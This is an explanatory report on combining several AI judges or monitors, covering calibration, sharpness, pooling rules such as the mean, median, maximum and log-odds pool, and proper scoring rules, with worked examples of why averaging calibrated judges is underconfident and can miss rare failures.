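# Calibration, sharpness and missed failures when several AI judges are combined

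## What are calibration and sharpness, and how are AI judges combined?

An AI judge is a language model that grades another AI system's output or estimates the probability that the output is faulty. A monitor is a judge that scores each of a system's outputs or actions while the system runs, and flags any whose score passes a threshold. Developers often have several judges or monitors, called a panel, assess the same item. They usually need a single verdict, so they must use a rule to combine the panel's verdicts into one probability or decision.

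AI judges are used mostly because there is too much for people to grade. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models on 300 patient records, with four scores for each model on each record. Human experts could not manage all 12,000 gradings, so three language models each graded everything, and the mean of their scores became the final grade. The AI panel generally agreed well with a set of 300 expert scores but was consistently stricter than the experts.

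### Why developers use more than one judge

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) lists some well-documented biases of single judges: a judge may favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, because it is long, or because the same model wrote it. A single judge is also noisy, meaning that its score for an item can be somewhat too high or too low for no systematic reason.

Averaging the judges' scores reduces both random error and any bias peculiar to one judge, up to a point. If n judges make independent errors that average zero and have equal variance, the variance of their mean score is 1/n of the variance of one judge's score. Nine such judges would cut the typical error to a third. A bias peculiar to one judge also shrinks to 1/n of its size, because that judge contributes only 1/n of the mean.

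The practice goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), by Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, who credit a 2023 method that used several large judges. At the time, most evaluations relied on one large model, GPT-4. Verga and colleagues replaced it with three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They measured agreement with human graders on three question-answering datasets using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The panel scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4, at between a seventh and an eighth of the cost.

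The panel's advantage was less clear-cut than it looks. Haiku alone slightly beat the panel on one dataset, and a prompt telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its lowest score from 0.63 to 0.73. Newer models have long since replaced all four, but people still commonly use a simple rule to combine the judgments of a few models from different families.

The weak point of averaging is that it assumes judges make independent errors. It removes only the errors that judges do not share. If every judge on a panel prefers longer answers, those answers also get higher mean scores, and *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) points out that the judges' agreement then looks just like agreement about quality. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested one panel of nine judges and found that it carried about as much information as two independent judges.

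### Failures, thresholds and false alarms

Call the faulty or harmful case a failure. The base rate is the share of all items that are failures. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures, so that the base rate is 1%. A monitor scores each output, and its developer has chosen a threshold above which the monitor raises a flag. The outcome might look like this:

| | Failures | Sound items | Total |
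|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises a flag | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Monitor stays silent | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of failures that get a flag, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of sound items that get a flag, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Only about one flag in seven marks a real failure, because sound items are so much more common than failures. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall or the false positive rate. Comparing two monitors by recall therefore means little unless their false positive rates are the same or close.

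Papers differ in which class they call positive, which causes confusion. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback that other models had written on students' Python programs. They treated valid feedback as the positive class, and most of their judges had a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%. This report treats failure as the positive class from here on. Under that convention, most of the judges had a false positive rate below 4% and a recall below 25%, meaning they missed more than three quarters of the faulty feedback. *Privacy Washing* (2026), which looks for contradictions within companies' privacy policies, also treats the fault as positive.

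Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides the problem Jain and colleagues found. About 7.5% of their items were invalid, so a judge that approves 96% of the valid items and catches 25% of the invalid ones is right about 91% of the time, less often than a judge that approves everything, which would be right 92.5% of the time.

Judges also differ in their threshold for reporting a problem. On one of the two datasets in *Privacy Washing*, Google's judge reported a contradiction in 6.5% of the pairs of statements, and OpenAI's judge did so in 16.4% of the same pairs. Neither judge had an explicit numerical threshold that a developer could adjust. When judges answer only yes or no, each threshold is implicit in the model, and combining the votes also combines the thresholds.

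### Calibration and sharpness

Some judges give a probability instead of a verdict. Calibration means that these probabilities match what happens: among the items to which a judge assigns 70%, about 70% turn out to be failures. In symbols, if p̂ is the judge's stated probability and Y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a sound item, the judge is calibrated when

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p, for every value p that the judge uses.

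Measuring calibration with finite data requires grouping similar probabilities. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which compares language models as forecasters, uses a common measure called the expected calibration error. The paper sorts the forecasts into ten equal bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the items. The weighting matters when failures are rare, because a bin that holds 1% of the items can be wrong by 50 percentage points and add only half a percentage point to the total.

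In the system with a 1% base rate, a judge that gives every item a 1% probability of failure is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 1% of the 10,000 items are failures. It is also useless, because it gives failures the same rating as all other items. A threshold at or below 1% flags every item, and a higher threshold flags none.

The constant judge lacks sharpness, because its probabilities never move away from the base rate towards 0 or 1. A sharper judge might assign 50% to 100 of the items, half of which are failures, and about 0.5% to the other 9,900, which contain the remaining 50 failures. This judge is also calibrated, but it separates a group with a high failure rate from the rest. A threshold of 10% then gives a recall of 50% with a false positive rate of about 0.5%.

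The constant judge resembles the "climatological" forecaster in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007), who issues the long-run distribution of the weather every day, regardless of current conditions. In the paper's simulation of 10,000 forecasts of a continuous quantity, a standard calibration check could not distinguish this forecaster from an ideal one who knew the true distribution each day. The paper recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Without that condition, a judge could maximize sharpness by outputting 0% and 100% at random.

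Sharpness has two technical meanings. Gneiting and colleagues define it as a property of the forecasts alone, regardless of the outcomes. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, define it as the variance of the actual failure rates across the different values a judge states. By their definition, the judge that outputs 0% and 100% at random has no sharpness, because failures are equally common in both groups. For a calibrated judge, the stated probabilities equal the actual failure rates, so both definitions describe the same spread. In this report, sharpness means the spread of the stated probabilities, and whether that spread is warranted is a question of calibration. Proper scoring rules, which grade probabilities against outcomes, take account of both sharpness and calibration.

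### Rules for merging the verdicts

Let n judges give probabilities p₁ to pₙ that an item is a failure. For rules that use votes, vᵢ is 1 if judge i flags the item and 0 if not. The log-odds of a probability p are logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The last column shows each rule's result for three judges who give 10%, 20% and 60%, with a flagging threshold of 50% for each judge.

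| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear pool with equal weights) | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 30% |
| Median | middle value of p₁, …, pₙ | 20% |
| Majority vote | flag if v₁ + … + vₙ > n/2 | no flag |
| Quorum rule | flag if v₁ + … + vₙ ≥ k | flag only if k = 1 |
| Maximum | largest of p₁, …, pₙ | 60% |
| Log-odds pool | σ( (logit p₁ + … + logit pₙ) / n ) | 26% |
| Weighted log-odds pool | σ( w₁ logit p₁ + … + wₙ logit pₙ ) | 38% with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 |

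The linear pool, which can also give the judges unequal weights, dates back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone, according to *Forecast combinations*, a review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022). In forecasting, equal weights have been surprisingly hard to beat, largely because estimating better weights introduces errors.

The median is less sensitive than the mean to one judge that goes wrong. For example, some software records a zero whenever a judge's answer is malformed, and Acharya and colleagues saw such failures in up to 33% of cases for their smallest judge on one set of multilingual prompts. But an outlying judge has little effect on the median even when that judge is right. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, uses the median of three judges for another reason, which is that the result is always a value that some judge gave. When the verdicts are 1, 1 and 0, the median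 is 1, while the mean is 0.67.

The rules are more closely related than the table suggests. With an odd number of judges and a shared threshold, flagging an item when the median passes the threshold is the same as taking a majority vote. Flagging it when the maximum passes is the quorum rule with k = 1, the any-flag rule. In general, a quorum of k compares the k-th highest probability with the threshold. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests the any-flag rule in reverse wording, accepting AI-written database queries only if every judge agrees. The "minority veto" of Jain and colleagues is a quorum rule in which 4 of 14 judges suffice to reject an item. (Names can mislead here. The "max voting" of Verga and colleagues seems to mean the most common verdict, so it belongs with the majority vote and not with the maximum.)

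A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 1/9, or −2.20. The log-odds for 20% and 60% are −1.39 and +0.41. The mean of all three is −1.06, which corresponds to 26%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this averaging of log-odds as perhaps the most natural way to see logarithmic pooling. On the log-odds scale, 1% and 0.01% are far apart, though as probabilities they differ by less than a percentage point. The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so an implementation needs a convention for handling them. Peng and colleagues return 0 if any forecast is 0 and none is 1, which means a single judge's output of exactly 0% can override the rest of the panel. Clipping the probabilities, say to between 0.1% and 99.9%, prevents this.

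The weights in a weighted log-odds pool can come from past performance. For judges that only vote, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) gives a judge of accuracy a the weight ln(a / (1 − a)), and adds or subtracts it according to the vote. An accuracy of 90% gives a weight of 2.2, and 70% gives 0.85. At 50% the weight is zero, and at 30% it is −0.85, so the rule reverses the judge's vote. The formula is optimal if the judges err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand. It is a reasonable starting point for Li's comparisons of two responses, but an awkward fit for rare failures. A single accuracy figure cannot describe a judge that passes 96% of sound items and catches 25% of faulty ones.

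Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right pooling rule depends on what the judges' numbers mean. The mean is right when each number holds under a different reading of the case and nobody knows which reading applies. Averaging the log-odds is right when, for instance, all the judges rely on the same evidence. If the judges have independent evidence and start from an even prior, the right rule is to add their log-odds instead.

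When monitors look for different faults, averaging their probabilities can underestimate the chance of at least one fault. Suppose one monitor gives a 30% probability of a security hole and another gives a 20% probability of a privacy leak. The probability of at least one fault is then between 30% and 50%, depending on how often the two occur together. The mean, 25%, is below that range.

### A good probability and a good alarm

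An alarm only needs the judge to rank items correctly, with failures above the threshold and sound items below it. Suppose the sharper judge from the earlier example divided all its probabilities by ten, giving 5% to the group in which half the items are failures. These probabilities would be badly wrong, and an estimate of expected harm based on them would be ten times too low. But if the threshold also moved from 10% to 1%, the alarm would flag the same 100 items. The constant judge, by contrast, is perfectly calibrated but raises no alarm.

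The rule used to combine several judges can determine whether a panel raises a flag, but a test at one threshold may not show this. Given reports of 0.3 and 0.8, Tammet and colleagues get 0.55 from the mean, 0.57 from the log-odds pool and 0.80 from the maximum. At a threshold of 0.5, all three rules raise a flag, so counting correct decisions would not distinguish them. At 0.6, only the maximum raises a flag.

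Any rule, and especially the mean, should be tested on whether its merged probabilities match the observed failure rates better than those of the single judges, and on whether the panel catches more or fewer of the rare failures than the single judges do at the same false positive rate. The results also depend on what the rule is compared with. The best possible combination is the true probability of failure given everything the judges reported, P(Y = 1 | p₁, …, pₙ), and finding it requires labelled cases or strong assumptions. The mean and the majority vote apply the same formula to every panel. If they miss a failure, the judges may have lacked the information needed to detect it, or the rule may have discarded that information.

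## What do proper scoring rules reward, and do they notice rare failures?

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each stated probability once the outcome is clear. A judge's score is its average penalty over many items, so lower is better. Let p be the stated probability of failure, and let y be 1 for a failure and 0 for a sound item. Two rules are in common use:

- The Brier score is (p − y)².
- The log score is −ln p for a failure and −ln(1 − p) for a sound item. Papers on AI judges often call it log loss or negative log-likelihood.

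A score is proper if a judge gets the lowest expected penalty by stating its best estimate, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this property essential, because a judge could otherwise improve its score by misreporting. Suppose a judge's best estimate is q but it states p. Its expected penalties are:

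- Brier: q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q.
- Log: −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), so it falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards.

Some scores that look sensible fail this test, including absolute error, |p − y|. A judge whose best estimate is 30% has an expected penalty of 0.3 + 0.4p for stating p, so it does best by stating 0%. The same holds for any estimate below 50%. A judge tuned on absolute error would therefore learn to give no warning of most rare failures.

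### How each score treats a faint warning

The Brier and log scores are both proper, but they differ greatly at low probabilities.

| Stated probability | Brier, if a failure | Log, if a failure | Brier, if sound | Log, if sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.21 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
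| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 2.30 |

Suppose one judge gives an item a 1% chance of failure, another gives it 0.01%, and the item fails. The first judge's faint warning halves its penalty under the log score but reduces it by only 2% under the Brier score. If a panel's rule for merging probabilities turns a 10% warning of a real failure into a 1% warning, the penalty will therefore rise much more under the log score than under the Brier score.

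Under the log score, a judge that gives 0% to a single failure gets an infinite penalty. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, note that some authors see this severity as an advantage and others as a flaw, since one such mistake permanently ruins a forecaster's average. Clipping the probabilities prevents infinite penalties. Li clips them at 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the penalty for any one item at 6.9. But this also treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, which matters if failures are rarer than one in a thousand.

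The Brier and log scores can show different gaps between the same two real judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) compared judges from four AI companies. DeepSeek's judge had a clearly better Brier score than OpenAI's, 0.072 against 0.167, but their log scores of 0.524 and 0.548 were too close to separate. A few confident mistakes by the DeepSeek judge could produce this pattern, because the penalty for each mistake is at most 1 under the Brier score but can be far larger under the log score.

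### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the Brier score into parts that correspond to different virtues of a forecast. Group the items by the probability the judge gave them. Let group k hold a share s_k of the items, with stated probability p_k and actual failure rate f_k, and let b be the base rate. Within a group, the average penalty is (p_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k). Averaging over the groups and rearranging gives

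Brier score = Σ s_k (p_k − f_k)² − Σ s_k (f_k − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term is the calibration error, which is zero if each stated probability matches the failure rate in its group. The second is the resolution, the variance of the failure rates across groups. Resolution lowers the penalty, so the formula rewards a judge for sorting items into groups with different failure rates. The last term, the uncertainty, depends only on the base rate, so no judge can change it.

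If a judge is calibrated, p_k equals f_k in every group, so the calibration error is zero and the resolution equals the variance of the stated probabilities, which measures sharpness. The judge's Brier score is then b(1 − b) minus its sharpness. This is a precise reason to follow the advice of Gneiting and colleagues to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. They conjectured that doing so would produce the ideal forecast, although their examples show that weak forms of calibration are not enough to guarantee it. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, set the same goal for combined forecasts, including those from the linear pool.

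*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that every strictly proper score, not only the Brier score, has the same split into uncertainty, minus resolution, plus calibration error. The measure of distance between probabilities depends on the score. For the log score, uncertainty is the entropy of the base rate, and resolution is how much information the judge's probability carries about the outcome.

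The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can fix poor calibration but cannot improve resolution. If a judge gives two kinds of item the same probability, adjusting that probability cannot separate them.

The same reasoning limits what any merging rule can achieve. Bröcker proves that a forecast computed from another forecast can have no more resolution than the original. A panel's merged probability is computed from the judges' separate probabilities, so it can have no more resolution than the full set of them. In Li's analysis of judges that vote, the best possible Brier score is the average variance left in the outcome once the votes are known, and the best possible log score is the remaining entropy. Adding a judge cannot worsen either of these best possible scores, but it may worsen the score of a fixed rule such as the mean.

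### Three judges and 100 failures

In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 outputs are failures. Judge A gives every output a 1% probability of failure. Judge B, which is sharper, gives 50% to 100 outputs and about 0.505% to the other 9,900, and each group contains 50 failures. Both judges are calibrated.

Judge C ranks the items badly. It gives a 0.1% probability of failure to 5,000 items that include all 100 failures, and 1.9% to the other 5,000, which are all sound.

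| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ten equal bins) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 50% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0075 | 0.0102 |
| Log score | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.079 |

Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, does not distinguish the three judges. All of Judge A's items fall in the bin from 0 to 10%, where the average forecast and the failure rate are both 1%. Judge B's items fall in two bins, and its forecasts match the failure rate in each. The measure corresponds to the calibration term in Murphy's formula, with absolute gaps instead of squared ones, but it has no resolution term. A calibrated judge that never raises an alarm therefore scores as well as another calibrated judge that finds half the failures, however narrow the bins are.

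Judge C gets a perfect result for a different reason. Its probabilities are wrong in both groups, but all of them are below 10%, so they fall in the same bin and the errors cancel. When failures are rare, most of a judge's probabilities are likely to fall in the lowest bin, and the measure then mostly reflects the gap between the average forecast and the base rate. Using bins with equal numbers of items would give Judge C an error of 0.019.

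*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) calculates expected calibration error with ten bins of equal size. The error was between 0.027 and 0.058 for seven of its eight AI judges. The probabilities were the judges' chances of agreeing with people's preferences between answers, and none was below 50%. A developer can learn little from good results like these about how a judge would handle failures that occur once in a hundred items. Li also reports expected calibration error, but relies mainly on the Brier and log scores, which need no bins.

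The Brier score distinguishes Judge B from Judge A. Judge B's resolution of 0.0024 lowers its score from 0.0099 to 0.0075, an improvement of about 24%. The log score improves by about 32%. Judge C gave its lowest probability to every failure, yet its Brier score is only 3% worse than Judge A's. Its log score is 41% worse. Judge C also has a resolution of 0.0001 under Murphy's formula, while Judge A has none. Judge C's probabilities are informative if their order is reversed, so a correction based on labelled cases could make it slightly better than Judge A.

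A judge can get a low Brier score without examining a single item. Judge A scores 0.0099 this way, compared with 0.25 for a judge that always answers 50%. Meteorologists therefore report a skill score, the proportional improvement over a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Judge A's skill is 0 and Judge B's is 0.24. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally improper, though for the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible when there are many independent items.

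### Scores as averages over alarm thresholds

Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) gives a way to interpret the difference between the Brier and log scores in terms of decisions. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of t and a missed failure a loss of 1 − t. Flagging an item with failure probability p then gives an average loss of (1 − p)t, and letting it pass gives p(1 − t). Flagging has the lower average loss exactly when p is greater than t, so t is also the best alarm threshold. A threshold of 1% suits a developer who considers one missed failure as bad as 99 false alarms.

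Schervish's theorem states that, under mild technical conditions, every proper score adds up these costs over all possible thresholds, giving threshold t some weight w(t) that is never negative. The penalties are:

- for a failure, L₁(p) = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, taken from p to 1;
- for a sound item, L₀(p) = ∫ t w(t) dt, taken from 0 to p.

The alarm goes off when p exceeds the threshold, so a failure adds a penalty at every threshold above p, where the alarm misses it, and a sound item adds one at every threshold below p, where it sets off a false alarm.

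*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth scores. If a score is proper, a judge whose best estimate is t minimizes the expected loss tL₁(p) + (1 − t)L₀(p) by stating p = t. The slope at that point is zero, so tL₁′(t) + (1 − t)L₀′(t) = 0, and therefore L₀′(t)/t = −L₁′(t)/(1 − t). Calling this common value w(t) and integrating gives the two formulas. The converse holds because stating t leads to the decision with the lowest expected loss at every threshold, and so also gives the lowest total.

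The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 2. The log score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%. Accuracy also fits this scheme, with all its weight at 50%. It is proper but not strictly proper, because a judge gets the same score for reporting 40% as for reporting 1%.

Judges A and B lead to the same decisions at thresholds below 0.505%, where both flag everything, and above 50%, where both flag nothing. All of Judge B's advantage comes from the thresholds in between. Thresholds between 0.505% and 10% account for 34% of that advantage under the Brier score and 71% under the log score.

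For a developer with a threshold of 1%, even the log score understates the difference between the judges. At that threshold, if a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a missed failure counts as 99. Judge A leads to a loss of 9,900 whether the developer flags every item or none. Judge B leads to 50 false alarms and 50 missed failures, for a total loss of 5,000. Using Judge B therefore roughly halves the developer's loss, but improves the log score by less than a third and the Brier score by about a quarter.

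The philosopher Levinstein uses the theorem to argue that proper scores have a practical meaning, because averaging the losses from the decisions someone might face produces a proper score. Choosing a score therefore means choosing which decisions matter most. The Brier score weights all decision thresholds evenly, which is an odd choice for a developer who would never set an alarm threshold as high as 50%.

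In practice, judges may distinguish far fewer thresholds than the integrals suggest. The four judges in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* used only 8 to 31 different probabilities, depending on the judge and the test condition, so 99 candidate thresholds produced as few as 6 distinct decision rules. If a judge's two lowest answers are 0% and 5%, for example, every threshold between them flags the same items, and the judge cannot help a developer separate a 1% risk from a 4% risk.

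### Giving rare failures more weight

Since the weights are a choice, an evaluator can shift them towards the low thresholds that matter when failures are rare and costly. Merkle and Steyvers study a family of scores with weights

w(t) = t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1).

Setting α and β both to 1 gives the Brier score (up to a constant factor), and setting both to 0 gives the log score. If both are positive, the average threshold is α/(α + β), so making α smaller than β shifts the weight towards low thresholds. With α = 1 and β = 99, the average is 1%.

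The choice of scoring rule can change which judge ranks best. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who forecast the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. The rankings from the Brier and log scores correlated at only 0.15. One forecaster, who had made some confident errors, ranked third under the Brier score but last under the log score. Ten forecasters are a small sample, but the result counts against the older view that all the usual proper scores produce much the same ranking.

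If the weight is concentrated too narrowly, the score mainly measures whether a probability is on the right side of the threshold, although it is still strictly proper in theory. With α = 30 and β = 90, nearly all the weight lies around 25%. Merkle and Steyvers point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% then gets practically the same score as one who always answers 85%.

A more tempting way to emphasize failures is to multiply the penalty for each one, or to score the judges only on failures. Both methods make a proper score improper. If failures count w times as much as sound items, a judge whose best estimate is q minimizes its expected penalty by stating

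wq / (wq + 1 − q).

With w = 99, a judge whose best estimate of the failure risk is 1% should state 50%. If only the failures are scored, it should state 100% for every item. Adding extra failures to a test set has a similar effect. A judge tuned on a set in which half the items are failures will overstate the risk in a system with a 1% failure rate, unless someone corrects for the difference.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in public debate, where people tend to examine forecasts only after a disaster. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, an Italian court convicted six scientists who had not warned the public, though higher courts later cleared them. If forecasters are judged only when a disaster occurs, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy.

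Their simulation compares three forecasters on 10,000 outcomes. One knows the true distribution behind each outcome, one always gives the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" shifts the true distribution far upwards. Over all the outcomes, the log scores are 1.22, 1.42 and 5.90 (lower is better), so the extremist is by far the worst. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the scores are 2.30, 3.03 and 1.88, so the extremist wins. This reversal occurs only when outcomes are hard to predict; if the available information nearly determines the outcome, the best forecaster also wins on the extreme cases.

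Selecting cases by outcome can also make a good judge look bad. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that even calibrated forecasts then seem to have underestimated the extreme events. Judge B, for example, gave the 100 failures an average probability of only 25%. An investigator who looked only at those cases might conclude that Judge B should raise its probabilities, but doing so would spoil its calibration. Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by forecast instead. Half of the items to which Judge B gave 50% were failures, as they should be for a calibrated judge.

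Scores that weight thresholds avoid the dilemma because they still count the sound items. In the simulation, Lerch and colleagues applied several proper scores that emphasize high outcomes, and each restored the correct ranking of the forecasters. But such scores do not necessarily make it easier to tell which of two forecasters is better. In a further simulation, they compared a correct forecast with one that made extremes too likely. When the weights focused on the far tail, statistical tests based on the plain log score detected the difference much more often than tests based on the weighted scores. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains this result. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares their log scores over all the observations, and a weighted score discards some of that evidence.

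## Why is the average of calibrated judges underconfident?

Suppose that half of a system's outputs are failures, and that two judges each look for a different clue. Each clue is correct 80% of the time, for failures and sound outputs alike, and their errors are independent. Each judge accounts for its clue's accuracy by reporting an 80% chance of failure when the clue points to a failure and a 20% chance when it does not, so both judges are calibrated.

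Both judges give an 80% probability of failure to 64% of the failures (0.8 × 0.8) and to 4% of the sound items (0.2 × 0.2). When they do, the odds of failure are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, but the average of their probabilities is still 80%.

| Judges' probabilities | Share of items | Average | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| 80% and 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
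| 20% and 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

The average is underconfident, meaning its probabilities are closer to the base rate than the actual failure rates are. If two judges each give an 80% probability of failure, the second judge's 80% is new evidence, but the average is still 80%, as it would be if the second judge had copied the first.

### The theorem and its proof

The example is typical. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness whenever at least two different forecasts have positive weight.

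Two earlier results support this conclusion. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent combination of experts' opinions*, considered experts who each work out the correct probability of an event from their own evidence. They proved that if the experts sometimes differ, a weighted average with all weights positive cannot be the correct probability given all the experts' probabilities. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proved that the average of two different calibrated distributions for a continuous quantity is never calibrated.

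The proof is short when each item is either a failure or sound. Judge i gives probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ. The weights sum to 1, and the average is p̄ = Σ wᵢpᵢ. As before, Y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a sound item, and E denotes the mean over all items.

1. Among the items to which a calibrated judge gives probability p, a fraction p are failures, so the mean of pY in that group is p². Over all items, therefore, E[pᵢY] = E[pᵢ²].
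2. Taking the weighted average over the judges gives E[p̄Y] = Σ wᵢE[pᵢ²].
3. For any set of numbers, the average square is the square of the average plus the variance: Σ wᵢpᵢ² = p̄² + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)². The last term measures how much the judges disagree about an item. If D is its mean over all items, then E[p̄Y] = E[p̄²] + D.

If the average were calibrated, step 1 would apply to it too, and E[p̄Y] would equal E[p̄²]. That requires D = 0, so the judges would have to agree on every item.

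The same equation gives the direction of the error. Calibrated judges all have a mean probability equal to the base rate, b, and so does their average. If we fit a straight line to the outcomes as a function of p̄, its slope is

(E[p̄Y] − b²) / (E[p̄²] − b²) = 1 + D / Var(p̄).

A calibrated forecast has a slope of 1. A slope above 1 means failure rates move away from the base rate faster than the stated probabilities do. In the example, D is 0.029 and the variance of the average is 0.061, so the slope is 1.47. The same slope appears in the table, where the failure rate rises by 44 percentage points, from 50% to 94%, while the average rises by only 30.

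The average also loses sharpness, because its variance equals the weighted mean of the judges' variances minus D. In the example, each judge has a variance of 0.090 and the average has a variance of 0.061, so the average is less sharp than either judge even though the panel has more evidence than either. The best possible combination, which gives 94%, 50% and 6%, has a variance of 0.132.

The theorem does not require the judges to have independent evidence. In the earlier example, Judge A gives every output a 1% probability of failure, and Judge B gives 50% to a group of 100 outputs. Judge A adds no information, so the right combined probability for the group is Judge B's 50%. The average is 25.5%, about half the actual failure rate.

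Better weights do not remove the underconfidence either. *Calibration, sharpness and the weighting of experts in a linear opinion pool* (2015) gives a formula for the best weights for two dependent experts, but the theorem still applies if both weights are positive.

The average is underconfident across items as a whole, but it can be too extreme on particular items. Suppose the base rate is 50%, one judge gives 90%, and a second judge, who has seen the same evidence plus a reassuring detail, gives 60%. The right answer is 60%, so the average of 75% is too far from the base rate.

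### Disagreement improves the score and spoils the calibration

An underconfident average can still score better than the judges it combines. For any item, the average's Brier penalty is the weighted mean of the judges' penalties minus their disagreement about that item. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, traces this identity for squared errors back to at least 1983 and extends it to a wide family of proper scores.

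The three judges who gave 10%, 20% and 60% have an average of 30% and a disagreement of 0.047. If the item is a failure, the judges' mean Brier penalty is 0.537 and the average's is 0.490. If it is sound, the penalties are 0.137 and 0.090. Averaging reduces the penalty by 0.047 in both cases. Under the log score, which is outside Krüger's family, the reduction depends on the outcome. Here it is 0.27 for a failure and 0.06 for a sound item.

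Krüger also measures how underconfident the average is. If a stated probability p is right, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p). The mean of p(1 − p) over a set of forecasts is therefore their implied score, and for a calibrated judge it matches the actual score. Krüger proves that if every judge's implied score matches its actual score, the average's implied score is worse than its actual score by exactly 2D. Disagreement counts twice because it makes the average's probabilities both less confident and more accurate.

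In the two-judge example, each judge has an implied and an actual Brier score of 0.160. Averaging lowers the actual score by 0.029, to 0.131, and raises the implied score by the same amount, to 0.189, so the two differ by 0.058. The best possible combination scores 0.118, so averaging achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement. Underconfidence accounts for the shortfall.

### The same effect when failures are rare

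Suppose a second judge, exactly as good as Judge B, assesses the same 10,000 outputs. If the two judges err independently among the failures and among the sound outputs, the expected results are as follows.

| Judges' probabilities | Items | Failures | Average | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 25.25 | 25 | 50% | 99% |
| 50% and 0.505% | 149.5 | 50 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.505% and 0.505% | 9,825.25 | 25 | 0.51% | 0.25% |

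The average is too low for the suspicious items and too high for the ones that neither judge suspects. It ranks the three groups correctly, so an alarm with a suitable threshold would still work. But the average never exceeds 50%, so a developer who uses it to halt the system only when failure is more likely than not would never halt it. This is true even though virtually all of the roughly 25 items that both judges suspect are failures.

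This error barely shows in overall statistics. The expected calibration error of the average is only 0.005 because most items are in the last row, where the gap is a quarter of a percentage point. The Brier score even improves, from 0.0075 for each judge to 0.0066 for the average.

### Averages of whole distributions

Some forecasters give a probability distribution for a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, instead of a probability for a yes-or-no event. Statisticians check these forecasts by finding the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome falls. If the forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the distributions are too wide, the percentiles cluster near the middle and their variance is smaller.

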